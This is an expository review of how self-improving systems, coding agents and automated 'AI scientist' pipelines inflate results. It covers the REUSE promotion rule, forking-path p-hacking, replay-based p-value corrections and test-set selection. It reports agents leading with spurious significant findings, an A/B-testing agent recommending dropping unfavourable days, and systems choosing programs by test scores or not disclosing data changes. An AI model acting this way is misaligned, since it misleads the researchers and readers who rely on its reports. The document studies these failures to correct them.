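Most self-improving systems have no human to judge whether a gain is large enough to believe. Sun and colleagues designed a rule for them called REUSE, which decides when a new candidate may replace the current version. They call this a promotion, and it is false if the new version is no better than the old one on the population that the evaluation cases came from. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, REUSE makes no false promotions in an entire run.

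The proposer, the agent that submits candidates, may use other data freely, but it learns nothing from the evaluation set except which candidates REUSE promoted. Suppose we write down one possible history of these decisions before drawing the evaluation set, for example that the second candidate wins in round 4 and nothing else wins before round 10. That history fixes what the proposer will submit in round 10, so those candidates do not depend on the evaluation cases and an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE makes the test for each possible history strict enough that the error probabilities for all histories add up to no more than 5%.

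REUSE's test uses only the cases where one version is right and the other is wrong. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of these cases on average, so the p-value is the probability of getting at least as many heads as the candidate had wins if a fair coin were flipped once per case.

The work lies in counting the histories. By round *t*, if *p* promotions have occurred among *K* candidates per round, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) ways to choose the rounds in which they occurred and *K*^*p* ways to choose the winners. Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. Each candidate's share of the total error probability α is

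δ = α × 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] × 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)] / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1)].

The extra factor of *K* in the denominator corrects for choosing among the current candidates. The two fractions after α divide the budget among rounds and numbers of promotions. Each set of fractions sums to 1 over an unlimited run, so the total never exceeds α.

With α = 0.05 and eight candidates, each candidate's share in round 1 is 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 / 8, or about 0.0016. By round 50, after three promotions, there are about 9.4 million possible histories (C(49, 3) × 8³), and each candidate's share is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. REUSE assigns half of each share to the promotion test and half to a lower limit for the size of the gain.

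A share that small sounds impossible to work with, but the required gain grows only with the square root of its logarithm. If two versions differ in whether they are right on a proportion *d* of cases, the smallest true gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*).

The table applies this formula with 10% disagreement.

| Point in the search | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 cases | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 cases |
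|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 50, after three promotions | 5.7 points | 2.6 points |

With 2,000 cases, a Bonferroni correction for the 1,600 tests in a 200-round run would require a gain of about 3.2 points in every round. Covering candidates that depend on earlier results raises the required gain in round 50 to 5.7 points. With that coverage, detecting a one-point gain would take about 14,000 cases in round 1 and 65,000 in round 50.

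Sun and colleagues show that a cleverer formula could not do much better. For a broad class of rules that promote candidates scoring above a threshold, they construct a proposer that can force a false promotion using only the promotion decisions, if the thresholds rise too slowly. The proposer uses each decision to learn which meaningless changes happen to raise the score on the evaluation set, then combines them, much as the leaderboard attacker combined random lists.

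### REUSE in 30 runs

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a standard problem, predicting whether a patch of forest has a particular type of tree cover from 54 measurements of the land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, suggested up to eight changes to a conventional machine-learning program, such as a different learning rate or a different subset of the measurements. They repeated this 30 times with different evaluation sets and judged every promotion on 50,000 held-out cases that no rule could use.

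They compared REUSE with several simpler rules. One, modelled on an automated alignment research project, promoted the candidate with the largest gain on the evaluation set. Another tested each candidate at the usual 5% significance level, and a third used the Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests.

| Rule | False / all promotions, 2,000 cases | True gain, 2,000 cases | False / all promotions, 10,000 cases | True gain, 10,000 cases |
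|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scorer | 75 / 390 | 7.04 points | 71 / 426 | 7.19 points |
| 5% test | 4 / 193 | 6.45 points | 3 / 243 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni | 0 / 38 | 2.35 points | 0 / 194 | 6.90 points |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 points | 0 / 177 | 7.19 points |

With 2,000 cases, 19% of the best scorer's promotions were false, yet its final programs were as good as those from REUSE. It accepted many useless or slightly harmful changes, the worst of which lowered the score by 0.89 points, but it also accepted enough good ones to offset them. It would therefore have suited someone who wanted only a better program, but anyone relying on it to learn which changes helped would have been wrong about one in five of those it accepted. Using five times as many evaluation cases barely reduced the number of false promotions, because the rule also accepts smaller apparent gains when there is less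 noise.

The count of 75 is approximate because a change with almost no effect could appear to help or hurt. When two versions disagree on 10% of cases, the difference measured on 50,000 held-out cases has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points.

The two simpler tests suggest that most of the false promotions came from ordinary noise and selection. Neither test corrects for candidates that depend on earlier scores, yet the 5% test made only four false promotions with 2,000 cases and the Bonferroni rule made none. The experiment therefore supports strict testing more clearly than it supports counting histories, which matters more when the proposer is better at exploiting its feedback.

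REUSE also benefited from a second dataset. Its proposer compared versions of a draft on 20,000 development cases and submitted a candidate to the evaluation set only when the draft looked clearly better. In a separate check of ten runs, it used the evaluation set only about 4.3 times per run. Several small improvements could therefore accumulate before one test, which is how the rule could reach a gain of 7 points with about three promotions. Submitting rarely also keeps the test less strict. If only submissions count as rounds and each contains one candidate, the smallest detectable gain at the fourth submission, after two promotions, is about 3.2 points.

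The comparison is not quite even, because the best-scorer rule made its decisions on the evaluation set alone, although its proposer also saw development scores. When Sun and colleagues had REUSE test a candidate on the evaluation set in every round, it still made no false promotions, but with 2,000 cases it averaged only one promotion per run.

They also checked whether the final test added anything to the screening. With only 500 development cases, a much weaker screen and 10,000 evaluation cases, REUSE promoted 47 candidates in ten runs, none of them falsely, and rejected all nine that were no better than the current version. Without the final test, the same procedure made six false promotions.

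REUSE also keeps a running lower limit on the total improvement. With 2,000 cases, this limit averaged 0.92 points, although the true gain was 7.02. Comparing the final program with the original gave a higher limit of 3.10 points, because it needed only one margin of error instead of one for every promotion. Even with this higher limit, a developer who had only the evaluation set could be sure of less than half of the true gain.

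### Where the guarantee stops

The experiment covers one classification task and a proposer that chose from a short list of settings. The mathematics also applies to a much more capable proposer, but only if the proposer learns about the evaluation set solely from the promotion decisions. That condition fails if an agent can read the test files, or if a language model saw the test cases during its original training. Bertran and colleagues could not fully rule out the second possibility in their own experiments.

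The guarantee also applies only to the population that the evaluation cases represent. Accuracy fell by at least 11 points on the new ImageNet photographs, even though they came from an attempt to copy the original procedure. A REUSE promotion on the old photographs would not have guaranteed anything about performance on the new ones. The rule also does not correct systematic measurement error, such as a grader's preference for longer answers.

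## Coding agents that choose their own statistical analysis

A coding agent is an AI system that can read files, write programs and run them. Researchers increasingly hand such an agent a dataset and a question and let it do the analysis. In the self-improvement loops described above, the test stayed the same while the candidates changed, but a coding agent also chooses the test. It decides whom to include, what to measure and which other factors to adjust for, usually after looking at the data.

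### Forking paths

P-hacking usually means trying analyses until one comes out significant, then reporting only that one. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argued that honest researchers can get equally misleading results. A researcher who runs only one analysis, of a hypothesis chosen in advance, can still get an invalid p-value if different data would have led to a different analysis.

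Suppose a job-training scheme has no effect, but a researcher notices that earnings rose mainly among the women who took part. The researcher thinks of a plausible reason and tests the effect on women. If earnings had risen mainly among men, the researcher would have found a reason for that too and tested men. The researcher runs only one test, but it is always the more promising of two, so the false-positive rate is close to 10% instead of 5%.

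Real studies offer many more choices. Gelman (2014), in *Questions about too good to be true*, noted that one unregistered study left researchers free to choose which cases to exclude, which comparisons to make and which colours to study. Gelman (2018), in *People are missing the point on Wansink*, worried that calling such choices cheating would unfairly accuse honest researchers, and that others who knew they were not cheating would conclude that their research was fine.

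Many-analyst studies, which give many teams the same data and question, show how much analyses can differ. In one, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. According to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

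Political views also mattered. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) compares the 42 teams that had stated a position on immigration. Each team had estimated how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates differed by 2.8 percentage points.

### Agents with assigned beliefs

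Miao and colleagues then gave the same question to agents based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty agents received a short statement of pro-immigration beliefs, and another twenty received a statement of anti-immigration beliefs. Each agent fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between the human teams. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes. Both groups got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and it grew again when they chose a result to report.

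The final reports gave little sign of this. Across four research questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and most human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 they checked. Miao and colleagues therefore propose comparing each result with those of other defensible analyses of the same data, which are easy to produce with agents. Their m-value is the probability that a randomly chosen alternative would give a result at least as extreme. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of the human teams' analyses, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection.

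The effect of assigned beliefs may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reproduced it with Sonnet 4.6 but not with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. None of the newer agents reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. However, they still selected results when given a different request.

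### Significant findings without any effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an invented employment-support scheme, each with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings, food insecurity and health, measured 6 and 12 months later. The scheme affected none of them. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants. They also asked it to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives.

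| Agent | Reported a significant result | Median number of tests counted | Applied its own correction | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 35% |

The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant main result. An analyst who ran 76 independent tests and reported the best one would match GPT-6-Luna's 98%.

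The tests themselves worked properly. In a companion simulation, Gunsilius and colleagues took the programs that agents had written for their chosen analyses and ran them on new data with no effects. The programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The excess false positives came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data.

The problem also occurred with real data. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies and either shuffled who had received the treatment or added an imaginary treatment, so that any effect found would be false. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97% of these 102 datasets.

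Agents may also help users who want a particular result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that assist with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Some users wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

### Why the agents' own corrections failed

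Most of the agents in the simulation noticed that they had run many tests and corrected for them. But the p-value they reported for the main finding was never the corrected one, and only 7% to 25% of the significant reports gave the corrected value near the start.

The instructions were partly responsible, because they asked each agent to save a program that computed the p-value of its chosen test alone. The 54% to 98% is therefore how often agents led with a significant test, not how often they claimed a real effect. Sonnet acknowledged in the opening of 65% of its significant reports that the finding did not hold up, for example because it failed a correction. Opus did so in 54% of its significant reports, Sol in 18% and Luna in 1%.

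The corrections themselves were also invalid because they covered only the tests that the agent ran, and not the others it might have reported if the data had been different. The Bonferroni correction that the leaderboard attack defeated had the same flaw.

In a re-analysis of a minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests, and its correction raised the p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on subsets of the data, the count ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the runs chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the original list was too short to be valid. They found 129 different analyses across the runs. A Bonferroni correction for 38 tests would have been enough to raise the p-value to 1.

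Sol's inconsistent corrections for multiple testing were another problem. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect on employment, Sol chose the same analysis each time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. The effect stayed significant in 30 of the 49 runs. It would have stayed significant in 39 if Sol had corrected only for how much the results influenced its choice of that analysis.

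### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate that dependence directly. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of *u*. If the analysis had been fixed in advance and there were no effect, the chance of a p-value that small would be *u*. The agent reports the analysis only on some datasets, though, so the relevant chance is the one among those datasets. By Bayes' rule, it is

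Pr(p-value ≤ *u*, given selection) = *u* × Pr(selection, given p-value ≤ *u*) / Pr(selection).

The ratio on the right is the multiplier λ. It is how often the agent selects the analysis when the analysis gives a p-value of *u* or less, divided by how often the agent selects it overall. The corrected p-value is *u* × λ. If the results don't influence the choice, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

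In the job-training example, the researcher tests women half the time overall. When the p-value for women is 0.03 or less, the p-value for men is rarely lower, so the researcher almost always tests women. λ is therefore about 2, which raises a p-value of 0.03 to about 0.06.

Gunsilius and colleagues estimate λ by rerunning the agent, which starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. They draw many random subsamples of the original data, typically a tenth of its size. They run the agent's saved program on each subsample to see whether the original analysis looks favourable there. Then they give new copies of the agent the original prompt and some of the subsamples from each group, and count how often they choose the same analysis. If *a* is the share that do so on favourable subsamples and *b* the share on the others, then

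corrected p-value = *u* × *a* / [*u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*].

The denominator is the overall selection rate, because a fraction *u* of datasets would be favourable if there were no effect. Two copies match if they describe the same statistical model and null hypothesis, even if their programs differ. The researchers draw subsamples without repeating any observation, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour.

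In the employment simulation, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again on 10% of the favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of the others. At the median multiplier of 19, a reported p-value must be below about 0.0026 to stay significant.

Because the corrected p-value is estimated from a limited number of replays, Gunsilius and colleagues call a result significant only if the upper limit of the estimate is below 0.05. With 640 replays per analysis, this reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. In the three real studies, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9% with 240 replays per analysis.

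In 19 of the 99 usable simulated datasets, no replay in either group chose the original analysis. The correction is undefined in that case, and the method treats the result as not significant. This lowers the error rate only slightly. Without those 19 datasets, the method produced five false positives in 80 analyses, or about 6%. But a researcher who commissioned such an analysis would have gotten no usable answer from hundreds of replays.

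The corrected test also misses real effects more often than a test specified in advance. When the scheme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect 49% of the time, compared with 79% for the test specified in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 88% and 99%.

The guarantee assumes that the prompt is fixed before anyone sees the data. It therefore does not cover a researcher who reads the first results and asks for something else, as the A/B testers did when they asked their agent about dropping a bad day. It also assumes that selection behaviour is stable, so that the multiplier on small subsamples is a good guide to the multiplier on the full data. This can fail if the agent responds to a pattern that is visible in the full dataset but too weak to detect in a tenth of it, and more replays would not help.

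The agent must also choose the analysis often enough for it to appear in replays, describe it accurately and judge matches correctly. The observations, or groups of observations such as countries, must be independent, which rules out most time series. Like REUSE, the correction does not remove systematic measurement error.

### Two published datasets

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the method to the immigration data from the many-analyst study, which covers 154,921 people in 46 countries. They wrote the prompt as if it came from a researcher working with pro-immigration groups, and asked for the most compelling finding. GPT-6-Luna tested six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate", even though that result went against the groups' interests. In countries where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher, support was 4.6 points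 lower on a 100-point scale.

The other dataset comes from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. It covers 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. Card and Krueger estimated that the higher minimum wage raised employment by 2.30 workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.055. When asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", GPT-6-Luna excluded managers from the count and reported an increase of 2.97 workers.

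| Data and agent | Reported p-value | Same choice, favourable data | Same choice, other data | λ | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, GPT-6-Luna | 0.012 | 16% | 6% | 2.42 | 0.030 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 13% | 7% | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18% | 9% | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.041 |

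The immigration result remained significant, but its subsamples contained 16 of the 46 countries, about a third of the data, and the theory requires subsamples to be a small fraction of the whole. Luna's minimum-wage result became borderline, with an upper limit of 0.052 on its corrected p-value.

In the minimum-wage replays, GPT-6-Luna had to decide how to measure employment and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. For both decisions, it chose each option 2 to 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result as when it didn't. AI reviewers still considered at least 98% of its analyses sound.

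Claude Sonnet's multiplier was 1.00 because it refused, in 97% of its replays, to lead with the most statistically compelling result. It recognized the Card and Krueger study in 19% of the replays, but disguising the data barely changed the multiplier. The same model reported significant findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so its refusals in the replays were a poor guide to its behaviour in the trials.

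The immigration result also had an m-value of 0.23, which would not raise suspicion. About 12% of the 811 analyses by comparison agents were at least as negative. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among analyses of one dataset, while λ measures whether the agent would have chosen the same analysis if the data had looked different. The m-value also depends on the choice of comparison agents. Adding agents with extreme anti-immigration views could make a very negative result look ordinary.

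### Unchanged estimates and changed verdicts

The June 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. They had two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, test the immigration hypothesis 20 times each on the many-analyst data. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, and Codex fitted an average of 18. They then repeated the experiment with a confirmatory prompt, which told the agents to select the defensible results that agreed best with the hypothesis.

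| | Neutral prompt | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates significantly negative | 19% | 26% |
| Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates significantly negative | 23% | 25% |
| Codex: runs that supported the hypothesis | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The estimates barely changed for either agent, but the share of Claude Code's verdicts expressing support rose from 10% to 90%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias in this setting was in interpretation rather than estimation.

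Much of the contrast with the simulated trials comes from what each study measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every model an agent fitted, while Gunsilius and colleagues counted only the result the agent chose to lead with. Choosing which result to lead with does not change the average. A typical Claude Code run fitted 53 models, 19% of them significantly negative, so the agent already had about ten results that favoured the hypothesis and could follow the instruction without producing more.

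The tasks also differed. In the simulations, an agent could report any outcome or subgroup, and every significant finding was false. The immigration study used a fixed hypothesis, and nobody knows whether it is true, so the 90% figure is not a false-positive rate. The jump to 90% does show that the verdict depended on the instruction.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the changed verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 written plans stated what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being significantly negative. With the confirmatory prompt, eight of 20 did. But missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the paper's figures imply that at least six of the eight confirmatory runs with a rule ended in a verdict of support, compared with none of the 11 neutral ones. Some runs also loosened their rule or switched to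 a more favourable one, and only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from ten with the neutral prompt.

### Pre-registration for agents

The most direct remedy is to specify the whole analysis in the prompt before the agent sees any data. Gunsilius and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-6-Luna to report a particular analysis whatever the result. It did so in all 200 replays, and the p-value needed no correction. They object that a full specification removes the flexibility that makes agents useful, and that researchers rarely provide one. Letting the agent explore half of the data and test its finding on the other half has a similar drawback.

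A plan that the agent writes for itself is a weaker safeguard. In the immigration study, every Claude Code run with the neutral prompt fitted more models than its plan implied, 2.6 times as many on average. Human teams also exceeded their plans, by a factor of 1.8. A useful registration would therefore have to fix the main test and the rule for reaching a verdict, and someone would have to compare the final report with it. The A/B testing team now does a similar check, auditing completed sessions for searches across outcomes or time periods, exclusions added later, and experiments extended after someone had seen the results.

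Pre-registration works best when the data do not yet exist. If they do, a researcher can try many analyses privately, then register the one that worked. The same problem arises when a researcher uses a language model to measure something, for example by classifying thousands of documents, because they can test different prompts before registering one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompt, settings and analysis, then running them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model before registering.

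Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews were AI-generated, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model 74% of the time for the reviews and 73% for the diaries. They also registered their own experiment. Of seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next model released.

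The diary result is less impressive than it looks. The test used 100 pairs of days and counted 53% or more as a false effect. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so 69% of such effects would disappear on the next model by chance alone. Thomas and colleagues chose a low threshold to detect small shifts, and also tested others.

About a quarter of the false effects still carried over to the next model. Models may share biases, which changing the model would not correct. Researchers also have to wait for a new model to be released, and it may be worse at the task. Thomas and colleagues suggest registering minimum standards for it, but these have to be precise enough for an outsider to apply.

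### Requiring attempts at refutation

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that every claim based on existing data come with the best available attempt to refute it. If an agent can generate an analysis supporting a claim with almost no effort, it can also be asked to look for ways the claim fails. Authors would submit analyses that reviewers could run, and reviewers would use agents to try to break them. Readers would treat a claim as a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

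Fa and Culjak gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no association. Each agent produced the evidence it was asked for. For each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, the first agent estimated a change of −0.045 points on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.068 to −0.023). The second agent's estimate, converted to the same units, was +0.005 points (−0.050 to +0.060).

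These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent found an analysis too imprecise to detect the association, which is not evidence that no association exists. A weakness of the proposal is that an agent told to refute a claim has as many analyses to choose from as one told to support it, and it can make a real effect look fragile by choosing imprecise tests. The rules for what counts as a refutation would also need to be fixed in advance.

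Fa and Culjak acknowledge the more basic limit that re-analyzing existing data cannot replace an experiment designed to distinguish between explanations. The automated system they cite for testing hypotheses works only with stored data. They expect that agents will eventually run such experiments in automated laboratories. That could work for a drug or a material, but a laboratory cannot vary a country's immigration or a state's minimum wage. For such questions, the closest substitute is to test the agent's chosen analysis on data collected later, such as the next round of the same survey.

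## AI systems that run experiments and write the paper

Some AI systems carry out a whole machine-learning study. They plan experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper on the results. They discard most of what they try, so a reader sees only the results left after a series of choices.

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that starts from a person's research idea. Its agents review the literature, write a plan and prepare the data. A module then takes one of the best programs so far, edits or rewrites it, and runs the new version. A language model reads the plan, the code and the output, and scores the program from 0 to 1 for how well it meets the plan's goals. The system keeps high-scoring programs for further editing, and finally writes a report.

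The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and several universities, also proposes the research ideas. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that explores a tree of experiments in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main research, and tests that remove parts of the method to see what each contributes. Each branch is a program with its results. A language model chooses which working branches to extend, based partly on their performance. At the end of each stage, the model picks the best branch, and the next stage starts from there.

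The system then reruns the chosen experiment with different random seeds and reports an average, which guards against a lucky training run. But the reruns use the same program and the same test data, so they cannot show whether the test cases happened to suit that program, or whether another program for the same idea would do as well.

People also selected among the system's ideas and papers. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. The system had proposed about 40 ideas, and the team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best paper from each set of runs. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Reviewers scored one of the three papers highly enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, point out that without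 this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater cost. That is a fair argument for crediting the system with the papers, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. Yamada and colleagues said they wanted to see whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

| Choice | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist-v2 | Can it depend on test results? |
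|---|---|---|---|
| Research idea | Person | Model proposes, people pick | No |
| Datasets and metrics | Agents, while planning | Model, while proposing ideas | Not if fixed before the first run |
| Program to develop further | Model scores each program | Model compares branches | Yes |
| Result to report | Highest-scoring program | Best branch | Yes |
| Paper to submit | User | People, from several runs | Yes |

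### Benchmarks, leaks and metrics

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested both systems for four faults. They invented a task that the underlying models could not have seen in training, which was to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles". They split the data as usual into training data for fitting a model, validation data for choosing between versions, and test data for a single final check.

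Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems favour easy benchmarks by asking them to choose four of 20 datasets of graded difficulty, listed in random order under meaningless names. In one condition, each dataset came with an invented record score, which was higher for easier datasets, and in the other there were no records. They ran each condition 1,000 times per system, although in many runs the system named no dataset. When Agent Laboratory chose, it usually took the first four on the list, in 80% of cases without the records and 82% with them. The AI Scientist chose from the easiest of five difficulty levels 18% of the time without the records and 47% with them.

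Both systems chose datasets before running any experiments, so their own results could not have influenced the choice. It is unclear whether The AI Scientist's preference would make its methods look better, because a high record is also hard to beat. Still, a reader who saw only high accuracy on easy datasets could overestimate how well a method works in general.

To test for data leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, either in all the data or only in the validation and test sets. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70% on the test set, so a higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test labels. Agent Laboratory exceeded this ceiling in one of 20 runs, with 71% against 70%. The AI Scientist exceeded it in five of 20 runs and scored 100% in three of those five.

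The code showed a different cause, as the systems had used only part of the supplied data or generated their own. The papers did not always disclose this. Neither system had trained on the test labels. In a later talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do look at test data during training, but the published experiments do not support that.

To test for the third fault, the misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure would give a worse score than the other. A system could make its results look better by reporting only the better score. The researchers ran each system ten times for each combination of corrupted measure and listing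 order.

Agent Laboratory's choice of measures depended mainly on which one the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whichever measure looked better. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs, but in 16 it used neither and substituted others, such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse, but a reader comparing two such papers could be comparing numbers that depend on the wording of a prompt.

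### Choosing after seeing the test results

The fourth fault is selection based on test results, which turns the test set into another evaluation set for the search. Luo and colleagues had each system run research projects on clean data and took five candidate experiments from each project. The candidates ranked in the same order, from first to fifth, on training, validation and test data.

They then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They ran each system's own selection mechanism on both versions, ten times for each of 20 projects. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same way in both.

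| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist-v2, original | The AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist never chose the fifth candidate in the original sets, but chose it about half the time once it had the best test score. In the reversed sets, its choices had an average rank of 3.5, compared with 3 for random choice, so test scores outweighed the training and validation scores combined. Agent Laboratory's average was 2.3, so test scores influenced its choices but did not dominate them.

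The ten repeats for each project are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than 200 independent trials would provide, especially for Agent Laboratory. The AI Scientist's shift is too large to be due to chance. A more serious limitation is that the reversed sets are unnatural. A careful researcher who saw a program do very well on validation data and badly on test data would suspect a bug and might avoid that program too. The experiment shows that the selectors use test scores, but because validation and test scores usually agree, it does not show how much this inflates published results.

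Suppose five candidates all have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors. The best of their test scores will be too high by about 0.5 percentage points on average with 10,000 test cases, and by about 2.4 points with 500. Testing on a small part of the data, as The AI Scientist sometimes did, therefore increases the overestimate.

The remedy, simple in principle, is to show the selector only training and validation results and have the system compute the test score once, after the choice is final.

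### Finding the faults in logs and code

A paper that reports the best of 30 branches can look exactly like one that reports the only branch. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters to an auditor. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects and asked a language model to identify the projects that had it. Half of them did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model read only the paper in one condition, and also had the code and the logs of every run in the other.

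| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after seeing test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

For selection after seeing test results, giving the auditor the logs and code as well as the paper raised the share of faulty projects it detected from 32% to 67%. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the sound projects either way. If one paper in ten had this fault, 22% of the papers flagged with logs and code would have it, compared with 12% of those flagged from the paper alone. Logs are therefore useful for deciding which papers to examine closely, but a flag from this auditor is far from proof. The researchers had also planted some of the faults, mostly data leakage and misused metrics, and planted faults may be easier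 to find than natural ones.

A workshop paper written by the AI Scientist passed peer review and reported that a proposed training method did not help. Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found about 57% overlap between the training and test sets, which could make the reported accuracies unreliable.

### One idea, many programs

A paper usually makes a claim about an idea, but a test score measures only one program that implements it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the score can depend on the implementation. They specified four ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as stopping its training early or filtering its inputs. AI agents then implemented each idea many times from scratch, for a total of 3,048 attempts on 31 prediction tasks. One type of agent could make only four calls to a language model. The other could read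 and edit files in a longer session.

In the largest part of the study, on 18 tasks, the accuracy of programs for the same idea had a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Random seeds mattered much less, since 69% to 83% of programs had the same accuracy with all three seeds. Rerunning one program with different seeds can therefore give a narrow spread while missing most of the uncertainty about the idea. Neural networks tend to vary more between seeds than these classifiers do, so the balance may be different for them.

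Small test sets explain some of the variation. In a typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25% and 87.5% on 160 test cases, a difference of two cases. But many of the differences were real, since among programs for the same idea, those that did better on one part of the data also tended to do better on another. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.68 for the two types of agent.

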